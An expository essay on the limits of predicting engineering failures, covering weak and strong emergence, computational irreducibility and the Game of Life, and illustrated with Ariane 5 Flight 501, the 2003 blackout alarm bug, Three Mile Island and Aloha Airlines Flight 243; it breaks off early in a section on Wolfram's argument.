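# Weak emergence, computational irreducibility and the limits on predicting system failures

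## What it means to say that a failure could not have been predicted

Before a bridge, an aircraft or a computer program goes into use, engineers try to work out how it could fail and do harm, and they change the design accordingly. Several fields have studied the limits of such prediction. Philosophers have asked when the behaviour of a whole follows from the behaviour of its parts. One of their answers, weak emergence, covers cases where it does follow but can be derived only by simulating the parts step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn a later state is to work through all the earlier ones. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can answer certain classes of question about computer programs. Sociologists have described accidents that, in their view, no amount of care would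 have prevented.

After an accident, "nobody could have predicted this" may mean any of these things, or only that nobody looked. If nobody looked, the remedy is to look next time, but if no method of prediction exists, looking harder won't help, and designers do better to limit the damage when the failure comes.

### Systems, hazards and neural networks

A system is a set of parts whose states affect one another, such as the cars on a motorway. At each moment every car has a position and a speed, and every driver speeds up or brakes according to the gap ahead. The rule that determines how the parts' states change from one moment to the next is the system's *microdynamic*. A *macrostate* is a property of the whole that consists in the states of its parts, such as traffic being at a standstill. A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as a standstill just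 beyond a blind bend. To predict that hazard, someone has to work out from the drivers' rule and the cars' present positions and speeds that the standstill will occur, before the next car comes round the bend.

A trained neural network is a system in the same sense, although nobody writes its rule by hand. It is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. In a common design, each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by their weights, adds the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −2, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight were −1, the unit would pass on 0.5. A network connects many layers of such units, and the largest networks have billions of weights. Computing the network's output from an input once is called a *forward pass*.

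A language model works on text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the next forward pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. The microdynamic is the forward pass together with the rule for picking a token, and "the answer is harmful" is a macrostate.

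A *training run* produces the weights. A computer starts with random weights, compares the network's output on an example with the output the developers want, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. The developers choose the examples, the size of the network and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the individual weights. Someone reading billions of weights directly can learn very little about what the network will do.

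Whether a system is safe can mean three different questions. A *single-run question* is about what the system will do from a particular starting point or on a particular input, such as what a car's brake controller will do at 80 kilometres an hour on this wet road. An *all-inputs question* is about whether the system fails on any input, such as whether there is any speed and surface at which the brakes fail. A *rate question* is about how often the system fails, such as how often the brakes will fail in a year of ordinary driving, and its answer depends on what counts as ordinary driving. An answer to one of these questions may help little with the others. A controller that fails once in ten million stops has an excellent rate, but there may still be a combination of speed and surface on which it fails every time.

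### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about half a minute after lift-off, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, traces the loss to a failed number conversion. The rocket carried two identical units that measured its attitude and movement, one active and one in reserve. A program in each unit converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number, called the "horizontal bias", increased with the rocket's horizontal speed until it passed that limit. The conversion failed and the processor shut down, as the specification required for any error of this sort. The reserve unit shut down first and the active one about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then processed a diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles hard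 over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The supplier had carried the unit and its software over from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. The routine that failed aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, which launch crews had used only once, in 1989. The number could not get near the limit on an Ariane 4 flight path, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast.

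To predict the failure, the developers would have had to work out the largest value that horizontal bias would reach on the planned flight path and compare it with 32,767. They had already done most of the analysis, going through the operations that could raise an error and finding seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they had a target of 80 per cent for the computer's workload and because they reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a wide margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data in this reasoning, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification.

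The Board judged that a ground test, with the unit on a turntable and simulated acceleration signals matching the predicted flight, would also have exposed the fault. The project had run many complete simulated flights, but with software simulating the two units. An earlier plan had included the real units in these simulations. Engineers dropped it in 1992, partly because the test electronics could not match the units' precision and partly because they regarded the units as already qualified. The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but still thought that a less accurate simulation with the real units would have been better. Here it made the slightly weaker claim that the failure "could have been detected". After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the recorded flight path reproduced the whole chain of events.

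This was about as easy a single-run question as a safety engineer gets, because the input that destroyed the rocket was the ordinary, planned flight.

The reserve unit was there to take over if the active one failed. A spare helps when parts break at random, because two of them rarely break at the same moment. But both units ran the same program on the same flight, so the second was certain to fail along with the first. The Board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of guarding only against random hardware failures and assuming software was correct until someone showed it was at fault.

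### The alarm failure in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It began in Ohio, where three of the utility FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off. The control-room operators did not notice because their computer alarm had silently stopped working a little earlier. Other people called to warn them, but the operators trusted their screens and discounted the calls.

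*Tracking the Blackout bug* (The Register, 2004) reports how engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, found the cause. A coding error let two processes in the alarm software get permission to write to the same data structure at once, and that afternoon they did. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop, unprocessed events piled up, and within half an hour the server went down, followed by its backup. Programmers call such a fault a *race condition*, meaning that the result depends on which process acts first. In this case, the two processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds.

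Mike Unum of GE told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without the bug ever showing. Shared among a hundred sites, that is only about three and a half years at each, and GE had over a hundred customers for the system. Even after the engineers knew the bug was there, they took some eight weeks to find it in the alarm routine, which ran to about a million lines of code. They reproduced the crash by feeding in alarms while slowing the program down, which widened the window in which the bug could occur.

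Ordinary testing is bad at finding races because each run tries only one order of steps, and most orders do no harm. Two processes of fifty steps each can interleave in about 10²⁹ orders. Reproducing the crash afterwards was a single-run question, and the engineers had a record of the accident to guide them. Before the accident, they would have faced the all-inputs question of whether any sequence of alarms, in any order of steps, leads to corruption.

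Unum doubted that more testing would have revealed the fault. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International seemed to disagree. He said that makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on how to build robust software, and that the same problems recur because developers lack the discipline to use it. I don't think the two views conflict, because Unum was talking about testing and Neumann about design. A programmer can require a process to take exclusive hold of a data structure before writing to it, and a reviewer can check that every piece of code that writes to the structure follows this rule. If all of it does, nobody has to consider the 10²⁹ orders. Neumann did not show that any particular method would have caught this bug in a million lines of C and C++, and Unum's employer had an obvious interest in the view that nothing would have. Still, a question about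 all possible inputs that testers have no hope of answering can be manageable for a designer who structures the program to make the answer easy to see.

Engineers can also guard against a failure without predicting its cause. The operators' main problem was not knowing that the alarms had stopped working, and a signal that sounds when the alarm program stops works equally well for a race condition, a power cut or a spilt drink. NERC, the industry body for the reliability of the North American grid, took a similar view of the grid as a whole in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It refused to count "the alarm processor failed" among the causes, traced the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, and called those causes preventable.

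### Perrow's normal accidents

Some accidents seem to result from an unlucky combination of small events, each harmless alone. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such combinations are bound to occur in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. A system is complex if its many parts interact in ways that are unfamiliar or hard to see, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, with little time for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in the sociology department does not spread to physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) explains and defends Perrow's theory, then adds a new category.

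His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. As Downer retells it, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and a faulty indicator showed it working normally. Stuck valves and hidden lights are common in a plant, and none of them alone would have struck an inspector as a warning. Downer concludes that accidents of this kind are impossible to predict, in principle as well as in practice.

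The claim that a normal accident could not have been predicted in practice is easy to defend. A plant with a thousand parts has about eight trillion different sets of five parts, and an analyst who gave each set one minute would need more than fifteen million years. The claim that it could not have been predicted even in principle seems to me too strong. Downer himself stresses that engineers learn nothing new about valves or lights from normal accidents. If so, they already had every fact they needed about the parts, and they missed the accident because there were too many combinations to check.

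Another reply is that nobody could have predicted that particular sequence, but everybody in the industry knew the danger of a reactor core losing its cooling. An engineer can ask how the core might lose its cooling, or what would contain the damage if it did, without going through every route. Perrow's theory still has some force, since each added safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. His critics and defenders agree that it covers a limited class of accidents. According to Downer, Perrow did not count Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents.

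### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's own category covers accidents where the engineers' knowledge was at fault and no coincidence was needed. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had believed that this could not happen. Metal strips called tear straps divided the aircraft's skin into panels ten inches square. If a crack started, the nearest straps would turn it aside, the skin would flap open over one panel, and the cabin would lose pressure gently and very noticeably. For extra safety, the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers also believed that fatigue cracks grow slowly, so inspectors would find one long before it reached that length.

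Engineers had tested these beliefs. They drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design life, and no major cracks appeared. The Aloha aircraft had flown 89,680 such cycles, well within the range tested, and engineers thought the number of cycles was the decisive measure.

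But the test section was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had always flown in warm, salty air, and the glue in its joints had bonded badly in the factory. Salt water crept between the sheets of metal, and the load that the glue should have carried passed to the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes along a line, then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the tear straps to stop.

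Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a technical assumption that turns out to be wrong although people had sound reasons to hold it. He argues that all tests simplify, and that engineers rely on the theories they are testing to decide what to leave out. A test without this weakness would have had to run for decades on hundreds or thousands of aircraft, in every climate and with every manufacturing fault. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in new designs and to recur until someone finds the cause, whereas a normal accident hardly ever happens twice in the same way. He does not think every aircraft failure is an epistemic accident. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes the loss of a panel from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024 to a simple and preventable error.

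Aloha is a less clear-cut example than Downer makes it. In *Boeing 737-200*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes warnings about the joint that began eighteen years before the accident. Airlines first reported corrosion in it in 1970. Boeing dropped the design in 1972 and issued instructions for inspecting the aircraft already built. By 1987 inspectors had found fatigue cracks at several of these joints, and Boeing raised its bulletin to an alert. The FAA then made inspection compulsory at only two of the joints listed in the bulletin. The joint that failed on Flight 243 was listed but was not one of those two. The official investigators named the airline's maintenance programme as the probable cause. After the accident, a passenger said that she had seen a crack in the fuselage as she boarded.

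I would split the case in two. People knew that the old joints were corroding and cracking, and an inexpensive order to inspect all of them was under consideration. On the available evidence, though, engineers did not understand that small cracks could link up fast enough to defeat the tear straps, and the FAA itself says that people knew the service history without fully grasping its implications. Because everyone expected a ruptured skin to flap open and be obvious, regulators left the thin fuselage skin out of a programme of special inspections for ageing aircraft, which removed one of the likelier ways of discovering that this expectation was wrong.

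### Six kinds of limit

People can therefore call a failure unpredictable because of quite different obstacles to prediction. Real accidents tend to combine these obstacles, so a simple example of each is helpful.

In the mildest sense, a failure "could not have been predicted" when a calculation would have predicted it but nobody did the calculation. For example, a lorry 4.3 metres high gets stuck under a bridge 4.1 metres high, although the driver could have compared the height on a plate in the cab with the height on a sign by the road. The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 was the same kind of failure, despite the flight's telemetry and thousands of pages of documents.

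A failure can also go unpredicted because the people making the prediction lack a fact. If a chain snaps under a load well within its rating because one link has an air bubble inside, even careful calculations from the rating would have missed it, and only somebody who X-rayed the link could have done better. People who lack a fact they need often don't know that anything is missing. Boeing, for example, didn't know that it was missing facts about cracks that join up.

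Sometimes people know everything that determines an outcome but can find the outcome only by running the system. One example is a sequence that starts from a positive whole number and halves each even number, or triples each odd number and adds one, to get the next. From 6 the sequence goes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. From 27 it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1, and nobody knows a formula that gives the 111 without going through the sequence. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls macrostates weakly emergent if people can derive them only in this way, and Wolfram's irreducibility is the claim that many systems have no shortcut. This limit matters less for safety if someone can run a faithful copy of the system somewhere harmless, because running the copy is a way of predicting what the original will do. It matters more when the copy is no faster than the original, when nobody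 knows the exact starting point, or when the question is about all starting points at once. For example, whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under the rule above is still an open problem.

A fourth obstacle is a search too large to carry out. Suppose that a control panel has 300 switches and that some complicated logic decides from their positions whether a valve opens. Checking one setting takes a microsecond, but checking whether any setting opens the valve at the wrong moment could mean going through all 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods can skip most of the settings for much real control logic, but nobody has found a method that does so in the worst cases, or proved that none exists. Computer scientists call such problems intractable. Perrow's eight trillion combinations and the 10²⁹ orders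 of steps in the alarm software are smaller examples of the same problem.

Some classes of question have no general method of solution, even with unlimited time. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no single algorithm can answer this correctly for every program and every input, so no checker can infallibly detect endless loops like the one in Ohio in all possible software. This does not rule out settling particular cases, and GE's engineers worked out in eight weeks how their own program came to loop.

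The last possibility is that the fact does not follow from the parts. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this strong emergence, and his example is consciousness. In his view, someone who knew every physical fact about a bat's brain could still not deduce that the bat feels anything. Other philosophers reject the example. Even a candidate is hard to find among engineering failures. Investigators could later explain the failures of the rocket, the alarm program and the fuselage from their parts, down to the conversion, the shared data structure and the row of rivet holes.

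## Weak and strong emergence

A traffic jam consists only of cars, yet it can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Philosophers call such behaviour *emergent*. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) describes emergent behaviour as arising from what the parts do and yet somehow independent of them. These two features seem to contradict each other, and accounts of emergence differ mainly over what the independence amounts to. Bedau takes it to mean that the behaviour of the whole cannot be derived quickly from the parts. Defenders of strong emergence hold that in some cases it cannot be derived from them at all. If a failure were strongly emergent, even a perfect simulation of every part might not reproduce it.

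### Bedau's definition

Bedau defines a macrostate of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's microdynamic and external conditions, but only by simulation. The definition applies to one macrostate of one system at a time. The microdynamic is usually local, meaning a part's next state depends on the parts near it, as a driver responds to the car in front.

The *external conditions* are whatever else affects the parts. In a closed, deterministic system, the starting state is the only one. On a motorway where cars join and leave and drivers sometimes brake at random, each arrival, departure and random braking is also an external condition. Given the rule and all the external conditions, every later state follows, even if the system is open or partly random. Nobody has a complete list of next week's random brakings, and Bedau accepts that such systems are predictable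 only in principle.

To *simulate* a system is to apply its rule to the starting state, then to each result in turn, feeding in the external conditions as they arise. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, contrasts a pendulum with a ball in a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time *t* is *A* cos *ωt*, where *A* is the size of the swing and *ω* its rate, so we can calculate its position after a million seconds without working through the swings in between. Nobody has a formula like this for the pinball, so we have to follow it from bumper to bumper.

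When Bedau writes "only by simulation", he means that no other derivation exists, not merely that nobody has found one. He says that even an imaginary calculator with vastly greater powers than ours would have to simulate, though she would do it faster. So a macrostate can be weakly emergent even if nobody has ever thought about it, and a macrostate that baffles everyone is not weakly emergent if it has a short derivation that everyone has overlooked.

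### The R pentomino and the glider law

Bedau's main examples come from the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are live and otherwise dies. This rule is the whole microdynamic, and the starting pattern is the only external condition. *Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016), a paper on physics, compares the position of someone watching Life to that of an all-seeing demon, because nothing about the system is hidden.

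Some facts about patterns in the Game of Life are not weakly emergent, because they can be worked out without simulating every step. A *block* is four live cells in a square. Each has three live neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell next to the block has more than two live neighbours, so none comes to life, and the block never changes. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. After four million steps, a glider with nothing in its way will be a million cells along.

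The *R pentomino* also has five cells: a column of three, with one more to the right of the top cell and another to the left of the middle one. Bedau asks whether it grows for ever, for example by continually producing gliders. After 100 steps it has become five blocks, a glider, a set of flickering bars and some unstable clusters. After 150 there are three blocks and two gliders, and the pattern is still growing irregularly. It settles after 1,103 steps, when everything except the gliders that have escaped fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells and never grows again. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern. The size of a starting pattern doesn't predict how long it will last either. The website Do the Math describes small patterns that die out after three steps and others, with fewer than a dozen live cells, that keep going for more than 17,000.

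Bedau's other example is the property of quickly producing a glider. He suggests defining this to mean that, within the first hundred steps, a glider appears and survives for at least twelve. An empty grid obviously lacks the property and a lone glider obviously has it, but for most starting patterns the only way to tell is to run them. Of two random fields Bedau shows, one had a glider by step 26 and the other had none by step 115.

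Even so, a law about this property is easy to discover. Bedau's method is to run many random fields and count how many quickly produce a glider. Most do, and with enough runs the count gives an accurate estimate of the probability *k* that a random field has the property. If 870 out of 1,000 fields produced a glider, *k* would probably lie within about two percentage points of 87 per cent. This estimates how often random fields quickly produce a glider, but finding out whether a particular field does so still requires running it. The estimate holds only for fields drawn in the same way. A value of *k* measured on half-filled grids would be badly wrong for nearly empty ones, where few cells ever have three live neighbours.

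Laws of this sort can also predict how a system responds to interference. Bedau describes a simulated world, devised by Norman Packard, in which simple creatures search for food and pass on their genes with occasional mutations. In one version, each creature also carries a gene for its own mutation rate. Over many runs, the rates tended to fall to a level that kept useful genes in the population while still allowing some new ones to arise. This suggested that the rates would rise again if the creatures suddenly needed new ways of finding food. Bedau and a colleague tested this by scrambling every creature's food-finding genes at step 333,333. The mutation rates rose sharply, the population recovered, and the rates fell again. An observer who had seen enough runs could expect this pattern, though nobody could derive it from the rules for individual creatures without running the model.

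Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that simulation is the only way to derive either of his Life examples. Life can act as a general-purpose computer, so no single method can tell for every pattern whether it will settle, but this proves nothing about the R pentomino in particular. His evidence is that people have studied such patterns for a long time and nobody has found another way. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, since mathematicians sometimes find unexpected shortcuts. Anyone who calls a system's failure weakly emergent in Bedau's sense is therefore making a conjecture about all possible derivations, usually based on a few unsuccessful attempts.

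### Chalmers's definitions and the overloaded operating system

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses the same two terms differently. He calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if no one could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the low level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the low level. Gliders are weakly emergent in his sense because someone who had read only the rule of Life would not expect them, although they follow from it.

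Chalmers accepts that what is unexpected to one person may be obvious to another. In an essay he wrote as a graduate student in 1990 and attached to the later paper, he calls emergence a psychological property. Whether something counts as emergent depends partly on how interesting an observer finds it and how hard it would be for them to deduce. When researchers call a language model's ability emergent, they often mean something similar, which is that the ability surprised them.

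One of Chalmers's examples, which he borrows from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that overloads when about 35 people are using it. The limit was a side effect of how the designers chose to share out memory and processor time. Chalmers counts it as emergent because it is an interesting property that was not one of the designers' goals.

Whether the limit on users is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense depends on what causes the overload. Suppose the computer has 1,000 units of memory, the system uses 300, and each user needs 20. Memory then runs out at (1,000 − 300) ÷ 20 = 35 users, and the limit is not weakly emergent for Bedau because simple arithmetic is enough to derive it. Now suppose instead that the users' programs wait for the same disk and push one another's data out of memory, in an order that depends on when each user presses a key. Then the limit may be derivable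 only by simulation, which would make it weakly emergent. In either case, the limit surprises the designers, so it is emergent in Chalmers's sense until they get used to it.

Ariane 5 Flight 501 shows the same difference. Its loss was weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, because it was unexpected, but not in Bedau's, because a short calculation would have predicted it. Calling a failure "emergent" in Chalmers's sense records only that people were surprised. Engineers on the next project need to know whether a calculation would have warned them. For the operating system, a trial run with 40 simulated users would find the limit whatever its cause.

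### Is weak emergence only in the mind?

For Bedau's definition to be more objective than Chalmers's, "only by simulation" needs a definite meaning, which is harder to give than it looks. Nobody can simulate every cell of an endless grid. Programs that run the R pentomino skip the empty regions, because a dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead. A simulation alone, however long, also can't show that a pattern will never grow again. People know that the R pentomino won't because by step 1,103 it has broken up into blocks and other simple patterns whose futures they can work out by reasoning. The derivation is therefore partly simulation and partly ordinary proof. Bedau's defenders can reply that the proof can't begin until the simulation has reached step 1,103, which seems a good answer.

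A more trivial objection is harder to answer. The argument "R pentominoes stop growing; this is an R pentomino; so this will stop growing" is a valid derivation that contains no simulation. The natural reply is that nobody could know the first premise without having run an R pentomino. But that reply makes Bedau's definition depend on how people come to know things, which he wanted to avoid.

In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) considers three reasons to think that weak emergence is a fact about us rather than about the systems we study. First, it looks like a mere limit on knowledge when compared with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers of its own. Second, people may call things emergent only because they don't yet know the simple explanation. Third, "complex" may just mean complex for humans. Bedau answers that the complexity is in the network of causes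 itself. If each event in a system depends on many others in an intricate way, the system is complex whether or not anyone tries to explain it.

The philosopher Jessica Wilson argues that a macrostate that is hard to derive may still be nothing over and above its parts, so the difficulty reflects only the limits of our knowledge. Berenstain replies in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that some limits on knowledge hold for every possible knower and that these reflect how things are. For example, mathematicians define an irrational number as one that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, and no one takes this to be a limit of human arithmetic.

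The reply works if there is no shortcut, but as Bedau concedes, nobody has proved this. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, offer a more exact result for systems that a computer can run. In their framework, whether behaviour appears emergent depends on the observer's formal theory, meaning the axioms and rules the observer reasons with, and not on the programming language or how the observer takes measurements. In certain systems, new information accumulates so fast that the behaviour eventually becomes emergent for every observer, whatever theory they use. Even then, some observer might predict any given finite stretch of the behaviour, and safety engineers deal only with finite stretches.

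Weak emergence might also come in degrees. As Tabatabaei Ghomi recounts, the philosopher Paul Hovda proposed in 2008 to measure it by how much computation a derivation needs. On this view, the fate of the R pentomino is more emergent than that of a pattern that settles after ten steps. Hovda acknowledged that the amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step, and Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that it therefore can't be an objective feature of the phenomenon. This is a fair criticism of Hovda's measure as metaphysics, but it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to run a simulation, who can time a particular program on a particular computer.

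Berenstain worries that Bedau's definition is too broad. A grid of cells may end up in a patternless speckle that nobody could have derived without running the simulation, and it seems odd to call this emergent. Berenstain therefore also requires the macrostate to be *algorithmically compressible*, meaning it has a description shorter than a list of all its cells. A chequerboard can be described as "alternate black and white", but a truly random grid has no description shorter than the list.

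This condition excludes less than Berenstain intends. "Start with an R pentomino and apply the rule 500 times" is a short and complete description of the state at step 500, even if that state looks random. Any state that a short program produces from a simple start is compressible, however messy it looks. The condition can exclude only states whose disorder comes from a disorderly start or a long series of outside influences. It would also be a poor way to identify hazards, because a state can do harm without having an interesting pattern. The corrupted data that stopped the alarms in Ohio, for example, could have done the same damage if it had been gibberish.

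The philosopher Philippe Huneman added a different condition, again as Tabatabaei Ghomi reports it. The details must be unpredictable without simulation, but the system must also show stable higher-level regularities, which people can find by *coarse-graining*, or replacing the detailed description with a simpler one. The glider law is one such regularity. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects to both Huneman and Bedau that the lack of a shortcut rules out only perfect prediction. Nobody predicts anything in the real world perfectly, so if emergence meant that perfect prediction is impossible without simulation, every natural phenomenon would be emergent.

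Bedau had already accepted much of this in 1997. He allowed that a knife's ability to slice bread may well be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules, and said that the breadth of his definition was no flaw. But knowing that a behavior is weakly emergent tells us little about whether we can predict it. Perhaps nobody could derive the slicing from the molecules without simulating them, yet cooks can predict it because people have used many knives. Weak emergence rules out deriving a system's behavior from its parts without simulating them. We can still predict the behavior from experience with similar systems or from a trial run.

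### A claim of strong emergence in Life

*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) argues that even Life may contain strong emergence. Schmickl tried to predict its large-scale properties with several kinds of model. *Mean-field* models, which describe the grid by averages and ignore where individual cells are, predicted these properties easily once he had fitted them to simulation data. A model built up from the small scale without such fitting failed badly, as did one that worked at an intermediate scale. Schmickl traced both failures to the formation of patterns. He suggested that some large-scale properties are strongly emergent because nobody can build a consistent model that explains them in advance from the small scale.

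A textbook calculation shows how patterns can defeat this sort of model. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the cells is live and that each cell is live or dead independently of the others. The rule of Life then gives the fraction that will be live at the next step:

28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁶ + 56*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵

The first term covers live cells with two live neighbours, and the second covers all cells with three. If half the cells are live at random, the formula correctly gives about 27 per cent for the next step. Applying it repeatedly leads to a steady 37 per cent, but real runs of Life from such starts end up with only about 3 per cent of cells live.

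The formula goes wrong after the first step because the cells are no longer independent. Live cells end up in blocks and other small clusters, where they keep one another alive. On a grid with 3 per cent of its cells live, the formula predicts that only about 0.2 per cent will be live one step later, since randomly scattered live cells would nearly always have too few live neighbours to survive. But if the live cells are all in well-separated blocks, none of them dies. The formula misses this because it doesn't take the cells' positions into account.

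When a model of this kind fails, then, the cause is a poor approximation. Schmickl cannot infer strong emergence in Chalmers's sense from the failure of his models, because anyone can deduce the fraction of live cells by applying the rule to every cell and counting. Schmickl's own simulations did this, and he fitted his successful models to the resulting data. If "strongly emergent" means only that no simplified model built from the small scale will work, the claim may be true, but it is then close to what Bedau calls weak emergence. The claim still matters to engineers, because a model that treats failures as independent can be badly wrong about a system whose parts influence one another, even if every number in the model is accurate.

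### Could an engineering failure be strongly emergent?

Chalmers counts consciousness as the only clear case of strong emergence and gives two arguments. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. If both claims are right, the facts about consciousness don't follow from the physical facts, and nature must contain extra laws that connect the two.

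Philosophers who reject this conclusion have replies to both arguments. Some say that the scientist, on first seeing red, gains a new ability, such as imagining red, but learns no new fact. Others say that a world can be imaginable without being possible, just as someone can imagine water that isn't H₂O. In 1997 Bedau made a more general objection, aimed at the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's definition of an emergent property as one that directly influences the parts beneath it in a way the parts themselves can't account for. He called this "uncomfortably like magic". He also noted that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, most of them about 25 years old, where one would expect an active field of research. In a later paper he concluded that a robust form of weak emergence is the only kind of emergence anyone is now entitled to believe in.

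Chalmers's argument that consciousness is strongly emergent concerns what it feels like to be in some state, whereas engineering failures are a kind of behaviour. He treats strongly emergent behaviour separately. It would require *downward causation*, in which the arrangement of the whole makes the parts do something that the laws for the parts don't predict. The only likely place he can think of for it is quantum mechanics, where on some interpretations a measurement changes a particle's state in a special way. He knows of no compelling evidence for other cases.

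In a talk on the subject, O'Connor uses variations on the Game of Life as toy models of weak and strong emergence. To illustrate strong emergence, suppose the game had an extra rule about whole patterns, which made a block vanish whenever a glider came within ten cells of it, whatever the ordinary rule said about the block's cells. Someone who knew only the ordinary rule would then make wrong predictions, even with a perfect simulation. A bridge or a rocket could fail in this way only if nature contained such an extra rule, and discovering one would revolutionize physics. Consciousness is the nearest thing to a real candidate. If it is strongly emergent and also affects what people do, an operator's mistake might not follow from the physics of the operator's brain.

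The case is much clearer for software, because a forward pass is only arithmetic. Given the weights, the input, the random numbers used to pick tokens and an enormous amount of time, a person could produce the same text with pencil and paper. Large computers may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding and occasionally the answer, but that order is another external condition in Bedau's sense. Chalmers lists connectionist networks, as neural networks were then called, alongside Life and the overloaded operating system as systems whose emergent properties can be deduced from the low level, though perhaps with great difficulty.

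Someone might still suspect that a network has strongly emergent behaviour, produced by an extra rule about whole patterns like the one about gliders and blocks. If a programmer had added the rule, it would be in the code and so part of the microdynamic. If the rule were a law of nature, the computer's chips would have to produce wrong arithmetic results whenever the network was in a certain overall state. Engineers could check for this by recording the numbers and redoing the arithmetic on a different machine. Chips do sometimes make errors, but these have ordinary physical causes, such as manufacturing faults or stray radiation.

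If Chalmers's argument about consciousness is sound, it might still apply to such a network. Someone who knew every weight might be unable to deduce whether the network feels anything, though they could work out every word of its output. Whether those words are harmful may depend on facts outside the network. If a user asks which cleaning products are safe to mix, the network's arithmetic determines its answer, but it takes chemistry to know whether following that answer would produce poisonous gas.

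## Computational irreducibility

A macrostate is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense only if there is no shortcut for predicting it, and Bedau could not prove this for any of his examples. Twelve years earlier, Stephen Wolfram had proposed that much of nature has no such shortcuts. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than the process itself carries out. If most complex systems were like this, engineers could learn how a system fails only by running it. Wolfram's case combines theorems with conjectures, and some features of an irreducible system may still be predictable with little computation.

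### Wolfram's argument

Anyone who knows a system's rule can find its later states by applying the rule step by step. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, observed that much of theoretical physics looks for quicker methods, such as the formula for a pendulum's motion. He argued that such formulas work because the physicist can do more sophisticated computations than the system does.

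A *universal computer* can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program. Turing proved in 1936 that such machines are mathematically possible. Wolfram expected that no physical system can do more than a universal computer, provided that a region of space holds only a finite amount of information and that information travels at a finite speed. His expectation is widely shared but unproven.

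If a physical system can act as a universal computer, then by the assumption no machine is more sophisticated than it, so no machine has the advantage over it that the physicist has over the pendulum. Wolfram concluded that there is no general way to predict such a system faster than it runs. Mathematicians have proved a version of this, discussed below, but it applies to the system's behaviour over all possible starting states, so individual runs can still be easy to predict. For example, Life is universal, but a block in Life never changes.

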